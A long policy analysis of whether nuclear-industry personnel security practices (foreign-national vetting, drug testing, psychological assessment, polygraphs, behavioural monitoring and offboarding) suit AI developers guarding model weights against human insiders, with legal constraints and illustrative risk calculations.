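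Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. This would avoid a legal problem for the developer but make it harder to offer the researcher an appeal. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter already directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies, including with vetting.

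Britain screens some foreign researchers through its visa system. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign nationals to get a certificate before they begin postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects. The scheme exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries without examining their individual ties.

### An idea shared in a meeting

A technology control plan works best when the controlled material is kept in a specific place. The company can lock a drawing in a cabinet or put a file on a restricted server, then check who opened it.

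Now suppose the Chinese researcher attends her team's weekly meeting, and a colleague mentions that training improved when he changed the order of the data. Everyone in the room has now learned the technique, and the remark was not logged and cannot be withdrawn. If the technique were export-controlled, the colleague would have made an unlicensed export by mentioning it to her.

Sensitive AI techniques probably aren't controlled at present, so an AI developer has no government list to show what it must withhold, as an aerospace company does when it checks a drawing. The developer would have to write its own list and update it as research moved on. Its staff would also have to remember, during technical discussions, which colleagues could hear what.

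Compartments work better than restrictions based on nationality because membership depends on the project, so colleagues in a compartment's meeting can speak freely. The developer can still leave a foreign researcher off the list for weapons testing if the law requires it.

### How strong is the security case?

People who want tighter limits on foreign staff worry that a government could threaten a researcher's relatives or recruit the researcher directly, and that nobody can fully verify a person's history abroad.

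Governments sometimes pressure people abroad through their relatives. In 2023, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return. Its organizers had flown his elderly father to the United States to deliver the message. China was pursuing the man as a fugitive, so the case shows what a government is willing to do but not how often AI researchers face such pressure. The same method would work on a US citizen with parents in China, but not on a Chinese national whose whole family lives in Oakland. Where someone's relatives live is therefore a better guide to this risk than their passport.

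Foreign governments also recruit people who are not their own citizens. Just Security reports that China runs talent programs such as Qiming and has pursued leading researchers who have no ties to the country. Prosecutors said that the convicted Google engineer, a Chinese national, had applied to a talent program in Shanghai. The former Twitter employee who spied for Saudi Arabia was a US citizen.

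AI researchers' histories may be easier to verify than those of most immigrants, since many have published papers with co-authors and studied under supervisors whom a developer can call. Military funding or an undisclosed contract with a state program is harder to find. But the danger may not lie in the foreign part of a person's history. The accused OpenAI engineer had an American degree and had worked at Meta.

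There is very little public evidence about how many spies work at AI developers. Several Trump administration officials have alleged that some Chinese nationals at technology companies share secrets with Beijing, according to Mint. Coxon has said he is 90 percent sure that China already has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim "really irresponsible" (translated from Antena 3's Romanian). Coxon worked on model training, not counterintelligence, and the reports of his interview mention no evidence that would let anyone check his figure.

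Excluding foreign nationals could still reduce risk if they were much more likely than citizens to become malicious insiders. Suppose that 80 of the 200 people with access to weights are foreign nationals, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a malicious insider in a given year, ten times a citizen's chance. The yearly chance of at least one malicious insider would be about 9 percent. Removing all 80 would cut it to about 1.2 percent, although 999 of every 1,000 people removed would have done nothing wrong that year. If foreign nationals were no more likely than citizens to become malicious insiders, the same exclusion would lower the chance only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

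A two-person rule would reduce the risk more than excluding foreign staff, without removing anyone. Even under the assumption least favorable to foreign staff, the chance that two of the 200 would become malicious in the same year is about 0.4 percent if they act independently. If each malicious insider had a 10 percent chance of finding a partner, the chance of a malicious pair would be about 0.9 percent, still below the risk that remains after exclusion.

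### What happened under the China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Over time, prosecutors charged more academics with hiding from universities and grant agencies that they had Chinese funding or appointments. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though some of the others were abroad or awaiting trial.

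The department ended the program in February 2022. It said it had found no bias in its decisions but acknowledged that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

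These answers measure fear better than departures. Worried scientists may have been more willing to take part, and many people who think about leaving stay. The researchers also used the addresses on scientists' papers to track moves back to China, which rose steadily. The rise began before 2018, so the China Initiative can't explain all of it.

The comparison with AI developers is also limited because professors expect to publish and collaborate openly, while a developer's staff know they are handling secrets and earn far more. Being asked about foreign contacts before receiving access is also less frightening than being prosecuted years later over a grant form. The survey is stronger evidence against unpredictable enforcement aimed at one group than against vetting itself.

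Driving researchers away can create a security problem, because they take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile program. An AI developer that dismissed its Chinese researchers could send years of unpublished results to its competitors.

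### What discrimination law allows

Federal civil rights law bars most employers from rejecting someone because of their national origin, and this protects noncitizens working in the United States. Immigration law prohibits discrimination based on citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, except where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Since no standing export control now covers model weights, a developer that banned Chinese researchers on its own initiative would struggle to use that exception.

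This problem has arisen with Coxon's aerospace model. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. It said the company had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations, but export law did not require companies to exclude refugees or people with asylum.

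It is safer for a developer to ask everyone with the same access the same questions. It could ask each person who can copy weights, including citizens, about close relatives abroad, foreign income, outside companies and approaches from government talent programs, and repeat the questions every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar at ISL4, where staff with the most sensitive access would report relationships that could expose them to coercion and get approval before traveling abroad. These duties would affect people with family overseas the most, but they would also apply to a citizen with a hidden business partner in Shenzhen.

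The developer should not copy the nuclear plant's practice of suspending access whenever a report raises doubt. A researcher has done nothing wrong when police in Chengdu visit her father, and she is less likely to report the visit if she would lose her job for doing so. The developer could instead move her to an interface that hides the model weights, keep paying her in full and help her contact the FBI.

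## Do drug tests, psychological assessments and polygraphs suit AI developers?

Questions about relatives and foreign income work only if people answer honestly. Nuclear employers also use tests meant to be harder to fool. Commercial plants test workers for drugs and alcohol and assess them psychologically, and the Department of Energy has given polygraph (lie-detector) tests to weapons scientists. These tests are much more intrusive than a call to a former employer, so an AI developer would need a good reason to use them.

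### Drug and alcohol tests

The danger of impairment at a nuclear plant varies with the job. A drunk reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, and a drunk guard is armed. In *Performance Monitoring Program*, a study for the NRC, Condon, Mirick and colleagues (2022) describe an impaired security officer as arguably a more serious matter than an impaired supervisor of general maintenance. Plants also test people after a safety or security event.

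The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, points out that a positive drug test shows that a drug was present, not that the person was impaired. Urine can test positive for marijuana days after the effects have worn off.

Few nuclear workers test positive. The table compares the nuclear rates in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* with more recent urine-test rates from Quest Diagnostics (2025), a laboratory company. Quest's figures cover all safety-sensitive workers whom federal rules require employers to test. According to Safety+Health's *Positive drug tests for U.S. workers at highest level in 20 years* (2022), that group includes nuclear workers, pilots, truck drivers and train conductors.

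| Reason for the test | Positive among nuclear workers, 2000 | Positive among all federally tested workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before access or hiring | 1.41% | 2.4% |
| Random | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| For cause | 15.6% | 12.6% |

The nuclear rates are old, and today's may be higher because a rule described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023) lowered the cutoffs for amphetamine, methamphetamine and cocaine and added several drugs to the test. In both columns, a test that follows suspicious behavior is far more likely to be positive than a random one. But random testing caught more nuclear workers in 2000 (204, against 138 for cause), because plants ran almost 52,000 random tests.

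Few jobs at an AI developer let an impaired worker do immediate harm. An electrician who works on live equipment in a data center could kill someone, so the developer has the same reason as a nuclear plant to keep that person sober. An engineer who responds to a break-in at 3 a.m. also has to decide quickly. In most other jobs, a colleague has time to notice a mistake. If a change to sensitive code needs a second person's approval and a 24-hour delay, as RAND recommends at SL4, someone who wrote it while impaired can withdraw it once sober.

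The nuclear fitness-for-duty program's limits on working hours would be more useful to AI developers than its drug tests. They generally allow no more than 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, and 72 in any seven days. An exhausted engineer is more likely to approve a colleague's request to copy model weights without reading the request. A developer could, at little cost, bar people from approving such requests after a long shift.

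Vulnerability to foreign recruitment is a better reason for an AI developer to test for drugs than the risk of accidents. Someone who depends on an illegal drug may need money and has a secret to protect, and a recruiter could exploit both. The National Safety Council says that random tests may deter drug misuse. Tests can also expose dishonesty, such as when someone brings synthetic urine to a collection site. According to a draft count by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 264 people tried to cheat on drug tests in the nuclear industry in 2022. About three-quarters of the attempts came to light in tests taken before access was granted, which applicants can anticipate.

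But the drug a developer would find most often is marijuana, which adults in California may legally use. It turned up in 4.4 percent of tests in the general American workforce in 2025, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Carrier Management (2024) reports that positive tests for marijuana have been rising in states that have legalized it and in office-based professions. Suppose a developer had 200 people with access to weights and tested them at the nuclear rate of 50 percent a year. If they resembled the general workforce, it would find four or five marijuana users a year, with no particular reason to think any of them disloyal. Firing them would give the remaining users a reason to hide their use, and someone who found out could blackmail them.

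State law would block much of this drug testing anyway. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing people for using cannabis off duty and away from work. Employers also may not act on a test that finds only the inactive traces the drug leaves behind. They can still forbid people to be high at work and can test for THC, the active ingredient, as some saliva tests do. The law exempts jobs that require certain federal background investigations or clearances, and it does not override federal testing rules. An AI developer that tests voluntarily would therefore have to follow California's limits, even though a nuclear plant can keep testing under federal rules.

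California's constitution also protects people's privacy from private companies. Employers may generally test applicants after offering them a job, but random testing of office staff is much harder to defend. In 1985, the Southern Pacific railroad fired a computer programmer, Barbara Luck, for refusing an unannounced urine test. A state appeals court upheld a jury's award to her in 1990 and found that safety did not justify testing someone in her job. San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further and bans random testing by most private employers. Before testing a worker, an employer there needs reasonable grounds to believe that the worker is impaired and that the impairment puts someone in clear physical danger.

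Fitness assessments are also harder to carry out on engineers who work from home, because they have no trained person nearby. The NRC has proposed letting professionals assess a worker's fitness by video, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, a trained person would still have to be in the room with the worker, partly because the assessor can't smell alcohol over video.

A developer could reasonably test the data-center electrician for cause. It has little reason to test researchers at all.

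### Psychological assessment

The nuclear psychological assessment has two stages because a written test alone can't establish that someone is unwell. Many plants have used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which asks people to mark several hundred statements about themselves as true or false. Some of its scales indicate problems such as depression or paranoia, and others detect answers that are inconsistent or implausibly virtuous. In the second stage, a clinical interview, the clinician can find out whether a worrying score reflects a serious disorder, a recent bereavement or a misread question.

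Plants use this procedure to keep dangerously unstable people away from reactors. This reason partly applies to AI developers. An administrator might publish a model's weights during a paranoid episode to keep them from imagined enemies, and the company could not recover the weights even if it treated the employee's illness.

The tests have limits even for instability. An early study of job applicants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that emotional instability has several dimensions that no single test can measure, and recommended combining personality tests with simulated situations and clinical interviews. Few studies had checked whether the tests predicted instability among nuclear workers. Even a good test can give poor results if it is administered carelessly. The Commission's *Information Notice No. 88-91* (1988) concerned improper administration of these tests and reminded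 plants to choose ones that give consistent results and measure what they are meant to measure.

Predicting betrayal is harder still, because a spy may be calm, sociable and well organized, and these qualities would help them both pass the test and spy. Researchers would also struggle to show that any test worked. At the illustrative rate of one malicious insider per 10,000 people a year, a study that tested 10,000 employees and followed them for ten years would include about ten malicious insiders, some of whom would escape detection. Ten cases are too few to establish which of several hundred test answers distinguish malicious insiders from their colleagues.

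The clinical interview is more useful than the questionnaire. A skilled interviewer may learn that an applicant is in severe distress or has come to hate a former employer, which could matter if that person is about to receive the encryption keys. Some insiders act out of anger or during a personal crisis, and an interview might identify a few of them. But it can detect only problems that exist at the time, so a researcher whose marriage collapses two years later would have passed.

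The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts when an employer can use either stage. An employer may not give a medical examination before making a job offer, and a psychological test counts as medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that the MMPI was a medical examination, even though the employer, a furniture rental chain, said it had used the test only to measure personality traits. An employer may ordinarily give a test of honesty or work habits before an offer if the test doesn't probe for disorders.

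Federal law allows an employer to require a medical examination after a conditional job offer if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. If the employer then withdraws the offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason was related to the job and necessary for the business. California requires the examination itself to meet that standard. Federal law does the same for examinations of current employees, so a developer would need a stronger justification to assess its existing staff than to assess new hires. A nuclear plant can cite a federal rule that requires the assessment, but an AI developer would have to persuade a court that it was necessary.

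Some psychological test questions can themselves cause problems. In the early 1990s, the retailer Target settled a California lawsuit over a psychological test for security guards that included questions about religion and sexual behavior. Few AI researchers would consider questions about their religion relevant to their fitness to train a model.

If a developer wants psychological assessment, it should assess only new hires who will have unsupervised access to weights, keys or identity systems, and rely on the interview. An outside clinician could tell managers only whether there was a concern relevant to the job. The Energy Department's weapons program already separates these roles to some extent. Under the rule in the eCFR, a site's medical director nominates a licensed clinical psychologist, whom a department manager must then approve. The case for even this limited use is fairly weak,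 given that the NRC has dropped the assessment for certain new reactors where workers could do less damage.

### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions than to the control questions as a sign of deception. The access rule for commercial nuclear plants does not require polygraphs. Until 1999, the Department of Energy used them only to investigate specific events.

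The change followed a spy scare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In 1998, American intelligence found evidence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American working at the Los Alamos laboratory. In March 1999, the department began screening about 800 people in high-risk programs, asking them about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorized foreign contacts.

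Lee's own polygraph gave little reason to trust the method. An examiner working for the department passed him in December 1998, but FBI specialists who later reviewed the charts disagreed with the result. The government indicted him on 59 counts over his handling of classified information, none of them for espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one.

The program still grew quickly. In August 1999, the department proposed testing 3,000 people, and that fall Congress told it to cover 13,000. Some laboratory employees protested. In December, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that testing 800 would be enough and that he would ask Congress to change the law. Instead, Congress expanded the program again in 2000.

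The scientists objected mainly that the polygraph lacked scientific support. In 2000, the Redmond Panel, convened by the House intelligence committee, found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the test. The panel considered this attitude partly rational and partly emotional. It noted that scientists prefer precise, reliable techniques and conceded that the polygraph was neither. It still called the polygraph an "essential element" of a counterintelligence program, useful alongside other tools.

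In 2001, Congress ordered the department to redesign its program in light of a scientific review that was already under way.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The review appeared as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council is part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and is unrelated to the NRC. Its committee considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The committee thought this was more accurate than anyone could expect a real polygraph to be in screening.

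The examiner still has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. A low threshold catches more spies and accuses more loyal people:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the low threshold, the share of failures who are spies is

(10 × 0.80) ÷ (10 × 0.80 + 9,990 × 0.16) ≈ 0.5%,

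where 0.80 is the chance that a spy fails and 0.16 the chance that a loyal employee does. Investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal people for every spy they found. If the workforce contained 100 spies instead of ten, about 95 percent of those who failed would still be loyal.

Raising the threshold lets nearly all the loyal employees pass, but also eight of the ten spies. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of loyalty. Among all employees tested, one in 1,000 is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 among those who pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow.

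An AI developer's short access list would not solve the problem. Suppose the company knew that exactly one of its 200 people with access to weights was a spy. At the low threshold, the spy would have an 80 percent chance of failing, but about 32 honest colleagues would fail too. Losing that many people, even for a few weeks of investigation, could stop the work. At the high threshold, at most one honest person would usually fail, but the spy would have an 80 percent chance of passing.

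The real results would probably be worse than the committee's estimates, which were based on 57 studies, most of them poor and all of them about specific incidents such as a mock theft. People know whether they took a file, but an honest person asked about ever revealing classified information to an unauthorized person may be unsure whether a remark at a conference counts. A trained spy might also learn to control the reactions the machine measures.

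The committee found evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups or are under suspicion can react on a polygraph as liars do. This should worry a developer with many Chinese researchers. A Chinese researcher who has read claims that the company is full of Chinese spies has good reason to be nervous when an examiner asks about Beijing, even if they answer truthfully.

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites 80 research projects that it says show accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. It argues that researchers can't reproduce real conditions in a laboratory and that the same bodily reactions occur in screening. But it concedes that most of the projects studied specific events. Even if screening were 98 percent accurate, so that 2 percent of loyal people failed, about 200 loyal people among the 10,000 would fail alongside the ten spies.

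### Admissions and deterrence

The strongest case for the polygraph is that people who believe it works may confess before or during the test, and that it may deter some spies from applying. Neither effect depends on the test's accuracy. A 1983 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted than about what the charts showed. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some value of this kind.

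The Energy Department also hoped that polygraphs would speed up interim clearances and let employees under suspicion resolve the matter quickly. Speed would appeal to an AI developer facing an eight-month wait for a clearance. But passing at the high threshold is hardly any evidence of loyalty, and many honest applicants would fail at the low threshold and wait longer.

Deterrence and admissions both depend on people believing that the polygraph works. AI researchers work with error rates every day, and many could reproduce the committee's table. A foreign intelligence service would also tell its agents about the table. Most confessions would probably come from honest and anxious people, who might admit to trivial things. A developer can seek admissions more cheaply through its yearly questions to staff, if it makes clear that lying will end a person's access.

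The National Research Council also warned that faith in polygraphs can lead managers to neglect other defenses. It advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to investigate further when an employee failed, and never to use the failure as grounds for action against them.

The Energy Department was slow to accept the review. In April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the program, arguing that it used polygraphs only alongside other information. Senators from both parties objected. That September, his deputy told Congress that the department should cut the number of people subject to testing from potentially well over 20,000 to about 4,500.

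The final rule, in October 2006, went further: the department, which guards nuclear weapons secrets, ended routine screening and required a specific cause for testing, such as signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power or a request from another agency. It still allowed some random testing, which the National Research Council had thought a better deterrent than tests at fixed intervals. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007, and its policy barred it from deciding access solely on the results.

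### What the polygraph ban leaves open

An American AI developer could not copy the original program, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even request a polygraph test, or to punish anyone for refusing one. Before the Act, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing polygraphs, according to Senate testimony reported in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

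Government employers are exempt. The federal government may also test some contractors' staff, including those who work for intelligence agencies, do atomic energy defense work or have access to top secret information. An agency could therefore polygraph an AI researcher who has a top secret clearance and works on a government project, but the developer could not use this exemption to test the rest of its staff. Other exemptions cover certain drug companies and security firms. A firm that supplies guards to nuclear power plants can test applicants for those jobs, but the plant can't test its operators.

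The exemption most relevant to an AI developer covers investigations of theft, sabotage and industrial espionage. If someone copied a secret training recipe, the company could ask an employee with access to it to take a polygraph, but only if it reasonably suspected that employee and explained why in writing. Without other evidence, it could not dismiss the employee for failing or refusing the test. California also bars private employers from making a polygraph a condition of employment and requires them to tell people in writing that they may refuse.

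Polygraphs have the most scientific support when used to investigate a specific incident, because the examiner can ask about one file on one day. However, a developer investigating an incident should already have access logs, and a record of who opened the file is better evidence than a polygraph result.

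## Can staff be monitored when they work remotely and change jobs often?

Nuclear plants rely on coworkers to notice when an employee starts drinking at lunch or comes into unexplained money. Such changes can be harder to notice at an AI developer, where coworkers may live in different cities and the manager may have joined the team last month. Access logs can show which files an employee opened, but they don't record these changes.

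### How plant workers watch each other

Nuclear plants keep monitoring people they have already approved because approval makes theft or sabotage easier. Insiders carried out or helped with virtually all the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known, according to research cited in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025).

Two federal rules set out what workers should look for. *Behavioral observation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that is part of the fitness-for-duty program, covers illegal drugs, alcohol on site or on duty, and impairment from fatigue or any other cause. Section 73.56 adds any behavior that might endanger the plant's safety or security, including signs that someone is planning sabotage.

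A welder might notice that an electrician keeps asking about pump rooms where he has no work, and tell a supervisor. When the reviewing official receives the report, he or she decides how much of the electrician's history to re-examine and can suspend the electrician's access the same day, although the rule in the eCFR sets a same-day deadline only for reports of arrests and other legal actions. If the electrician appears drunk or exhausted, the plant must take him off the job immediately, as the NRC notes in its June proposal.

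Observing staff is a fairly good way to find those who are impaired. In the nuclear industry's figures for 2000, drug tests prompted by suspicious behavior were 40 times as likely to be positive as random tests. Disloyalty has fewer visible signs, and too few cases are known to calculate a comparable figure.

Watching strangers is much less reliable. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed an airport program that trained officers to spot suspicious passengers. The office cited research showing that people detect deception from behavior no better than chance, or only slightly better. A plant worker has the advantage of knowing how a colleague normally behaves.

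Observers need to spend time with someone to learn what is normal for that person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared in 2014, recommends observing each person on several occasions, because seeing someone only at the morning safety meeting is not enough to judge whether they are fit for work. The report's 18 recommendations also include telling staff which behaviors matter, protecting people who report a colleague, and measuring whether the program works. Oak Ridge drew them from existing research and programs at other organizations, so they are informed advice rather than tested methods.

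### What a video call leaves out

A remote researcher's colleagues may see little more than the equivalent of that morning meeting, a half-hour video call on which the researcher can keep the camera off. They can't tell who else is in the room or whether someone else does the work after the call.

Remote workers also lose some informal safeguards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of asking a coworker, "Did you really send me that email?" They add that homes, shared offices and conference venues make it easier for a stranger to read a screen or take a laptop.

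AI developers are not fully remote, however. In job advertisements, Anthropic has asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, and OpenAI has described a three-day office week. Colleagues who share an office three days a week can get to know each other's habits if they are in on the same days.

Frequent changes of manager are harder to deal with. A plant supervisor reviews each worker every year, but a manager who has supervised a researcher for two months has no earlier behavior to compare with. Nuclear rules require an interview when a supervisor has seen too little of a worker, but an interview would not show the new manager how the researcher behaved before.

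A developer could give each person with sensitive access a contact on the security team who stays the same when managers change. They might meet in person every three months. If each contact could get to know 50 people, four contacts would be enough for 200. A contact would see less than a coworker does, but could notice a change over a year.

Even the nuclear industry needs some adjustment of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report warns that a program designed for an operating plant can't be moved unchanged to a construction site, partly because construction workers come and go more often.

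### Checking people again

Many AI researchers would leave before a nuclear plant's first recheck, which is due within three or five years, depending on the job.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of new hires at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These estimates are more than a year old and cover employees in general, so turnover among researchers with access to weights may be different. If people kept leaving OpenAI at the same pace, about 55 percent of a year's hires would still be there after three years, and only about 37 percent after five.

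Repeating checks when a person's access changes would make more sense. A researcher who moves from a product team to one that handles weights should go through the checks for the new job, even if the company hired them only six months earlier. People who stay in the most sensitive jobs would still need regular checks, which RAND recommends every six months at SL3.

California limits how employers can use arrests, so a developer there can't copy the nuclear plant's requirement that staff report every arrest. In any case, asking staff each year about outside companies and foreign income is more relevant to the known cases of AI theft than searching court records again.

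### Software that learns what is normal

Software can replace some of the observation that remote work removes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for behavior analytics at ISL3. This software learns how each account is normally used and flags large departures from that pattern. It also covers the automated accounts that programs use.

Baweja and colleagues write that these systems can use data on how people move around a building, which areas they enter, their network activity and their digital communications. The software might learn when a researcher logs in, which devices she uses, which code she opens and how much data she copies. It could then raise an alert if she entered a compartment by a new route or downloaded far more than usual.

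An alert means only that an account has done something unusual. An analyst would normally look first for an innocent explanation, such as a transfer to a new project, and then ask the researcher or her manager. If nobody could explain the activity, or if files seemed to have left the company, the analyst would pass the case to someone with the authority to suspend access. An AI developer could assign this decision to one reviewing official, as a nuclear plant does, so that the same person sees the alert, any reports from colleagues and the researcher's earlier checks.

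Baweja and colleagues, who studied such systems for nuclear sites, want people to make the final decision and be able to explain it. They warn that people tend to trust automated results even when the results are wrong. Missing an insider can lead to a theft, and a false alarm can damage an innocent person's reputation or cause them to lose their job.

#### How accurate is it?

Confirmed insiders are so rare that researchers have few real examples to test the software on. Baweja and colleagues say that evaluations therefore use substitute measures, which may not predict how well a system works in practice.

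Two published studies have tested these substitutes. In 2013, Ted Senator and colleagues tested a system on real computer records from about 5,500 employees of a company, after a separate team had planted imitation insider activity in them. The system ranked each employee's activity for each day, and the planted activity was 65 times as common among the 50 most suspicious entries as in the records overall. In 2020, Duc Le and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada used records from a simulated company. At best, they detected 85 percent of the malicious insiders, with a false-positive rate of 0.78 percent.

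Those results are impressive, but even a false-positive rate of 0.78 percent is a problem in a large company. Among 5,000 employees, the software would flag about 39 honest people. At the illustrative rate of one malicious insider per 10,000 people a year, it would flag roughly 90 honest employees for every malicious one it caught. If it reassessed all 5,000 employees each month, analysts could face more than 400 false alarms a year.

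Monitoring only the 200 people with access to weights would not improve the ratio, but it would reduce false alarms to one or two a month, few enough for analysts to investigate each one properly.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher at an AI developer, because researchers have less regular habits than simulated office workers. A researcher who joins a new project may open a hundred unfamiliar documents in a week. She may work until 3 a.m. before a deadline. If she asks an AI coding assistant to fix a bug, the assistant may read thousands of files through her account in a few minutes.

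A thief may do nothing unusual. Someone whose job is to improve a training recipe has to read it. If that person copies a few pages a day from the first week, the monitoring software may learn to treat the copying as normal. Compartments help because they give the software a fixed rule to check. Opening a document outside one's compartment is suspicious even for someone who does it every day.

#### What the software cannot see

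Even simple records can mislead. According to the indictment in the Google case, the engineer copied information into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors also said that another employee scanned the engineer's badge at a Google building while the engineer was in China. Software that relied on badge records would have placed him in the office, although anyone sitting near him could have seen that he was away.

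The software also can't detect researchers talking over dinner or someone photographing a screen with a personal phone. A company could record more of what its staff say, but California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. European rules are stricter in other ways. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights sided with a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages without telling him in advance how far its monitoring went. The European Union also bans most workplace AI systems that infer emotions from faces or voices.

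Monitoring itself creates a security risk. A file showing which researchers are unhappy, in debt or worried about relatives abroad would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. The developer would have to protect that file about as carefully as its training recipes. Monitoring can also discourage whistleblowers, which is another reason to limit it to people with sensitive access.

### RAND's stricter measures

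Above ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add progressively tighter limits on how people work. Some resemble nuclear practice, while others come from intelligence agencies or banks:

| Measure | Level | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior analytics | ISL3 | Has the same aim as behavioral observation, but the power-plant rule does not require the software |
| Random spot checks of desks, devices and documents | ISL3 | Random drug tests are the nearest equivalent |
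| Remote work only from approved fixed locations | ISL4 | None; remote workers who could affect a plant need authorization, but the access rule does not say where they must work |
| Approval for foreign travel, and reports of risky relationships | ISL4 | None for ordinary plant workers; weapons workers have similar duties because they hold clearances |
| Compulsory leave and rotation of duties | ISL4 | None; fatigue rules require days off, but only for rest |
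| Searches on leaving secure areas | ISL4 | Sites with weapons-usable material search people on the way out |
| No remote work on protected insights | ISL5 | Classified weapons work takes place in approved facilities |
| Housing on or beside the site, where necessary | ISL5 | None in normal operation |

Remote work becomes harder to allow at higher levels partly because homes are difficult to spot-check. An inspector can walk through an office and look for a training recipe left on a desk. Doing the same in someone's home would be far more intrusive, and the employee could put documents away before letting the inspector in.

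At ISL4, staff could therefore access insights remotely only from a few fixed offices with approved physical security and monitoring. That would rule out hotels, shared workspaces and probably most homes, even with an encrypted connection. A developer with researchers in several cities could open a small secure office in each one. This would cost more than letting people work at home, but colleagues would see each other often enough to notice changes in one another.

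Compulsory leave works by giving someone else the absent person's duties. American bank regulators encourage banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away for two consecutive weeks, because many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. At an AI developer, compulsory leave would work best for administrators. An administrator who had created a secret account might have to keep deleting traces of it, and a replacement could find any that appeared during the leave. Leave would do little against a researcher who has already memorized a recipe.

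ISL4 also includes a surveillance program that goes well beyond the power-plant rule. It would combine records of building entries, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, the content of employees' communications, and whom they contact. Combining these records could reveal a pattern that no single record shows, but it could also make a researcher look suspicious for visiting her parents in a high-risk place and then sending a lot of messages about the trip. A human reviewer would need enough context to recognize the innocent explanation.

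Few nuclear workers have to live where they work. The NRC's June proposal includes alternative limits on working hours for "sequestration events", when a plant keeps essential staff on site during an emergency such as an epidemic. Sequestration is temporary and meant to keep the plant running.

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos is a closer precedent. The US government housed atomic scientists there behind fences and censored their mail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who lived on the site, still met a Soviet courier in nearby Santa Fe in 1945 and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Isolation reduces the number of people who can approach researchers, but it doesn't stop a researcher who already wants to help another country.

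### When a researcher leaves

A researcher's departure may be a greater risk to an AI developer than years of remote work. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, which suggests that departing staff often join a direct competitor. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee.

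RAND expects orderly offboarding starting at ISL2. When someone leaves, the company closes their accounts, ends their building access, collects laptops and storage devices, and gets confirmation that no company data remains in personal accounts. It also reminds them which confidentiality duties continue. At ISL3, staff would sign a separate agreement for each compartment, which should make the reminder more specific.

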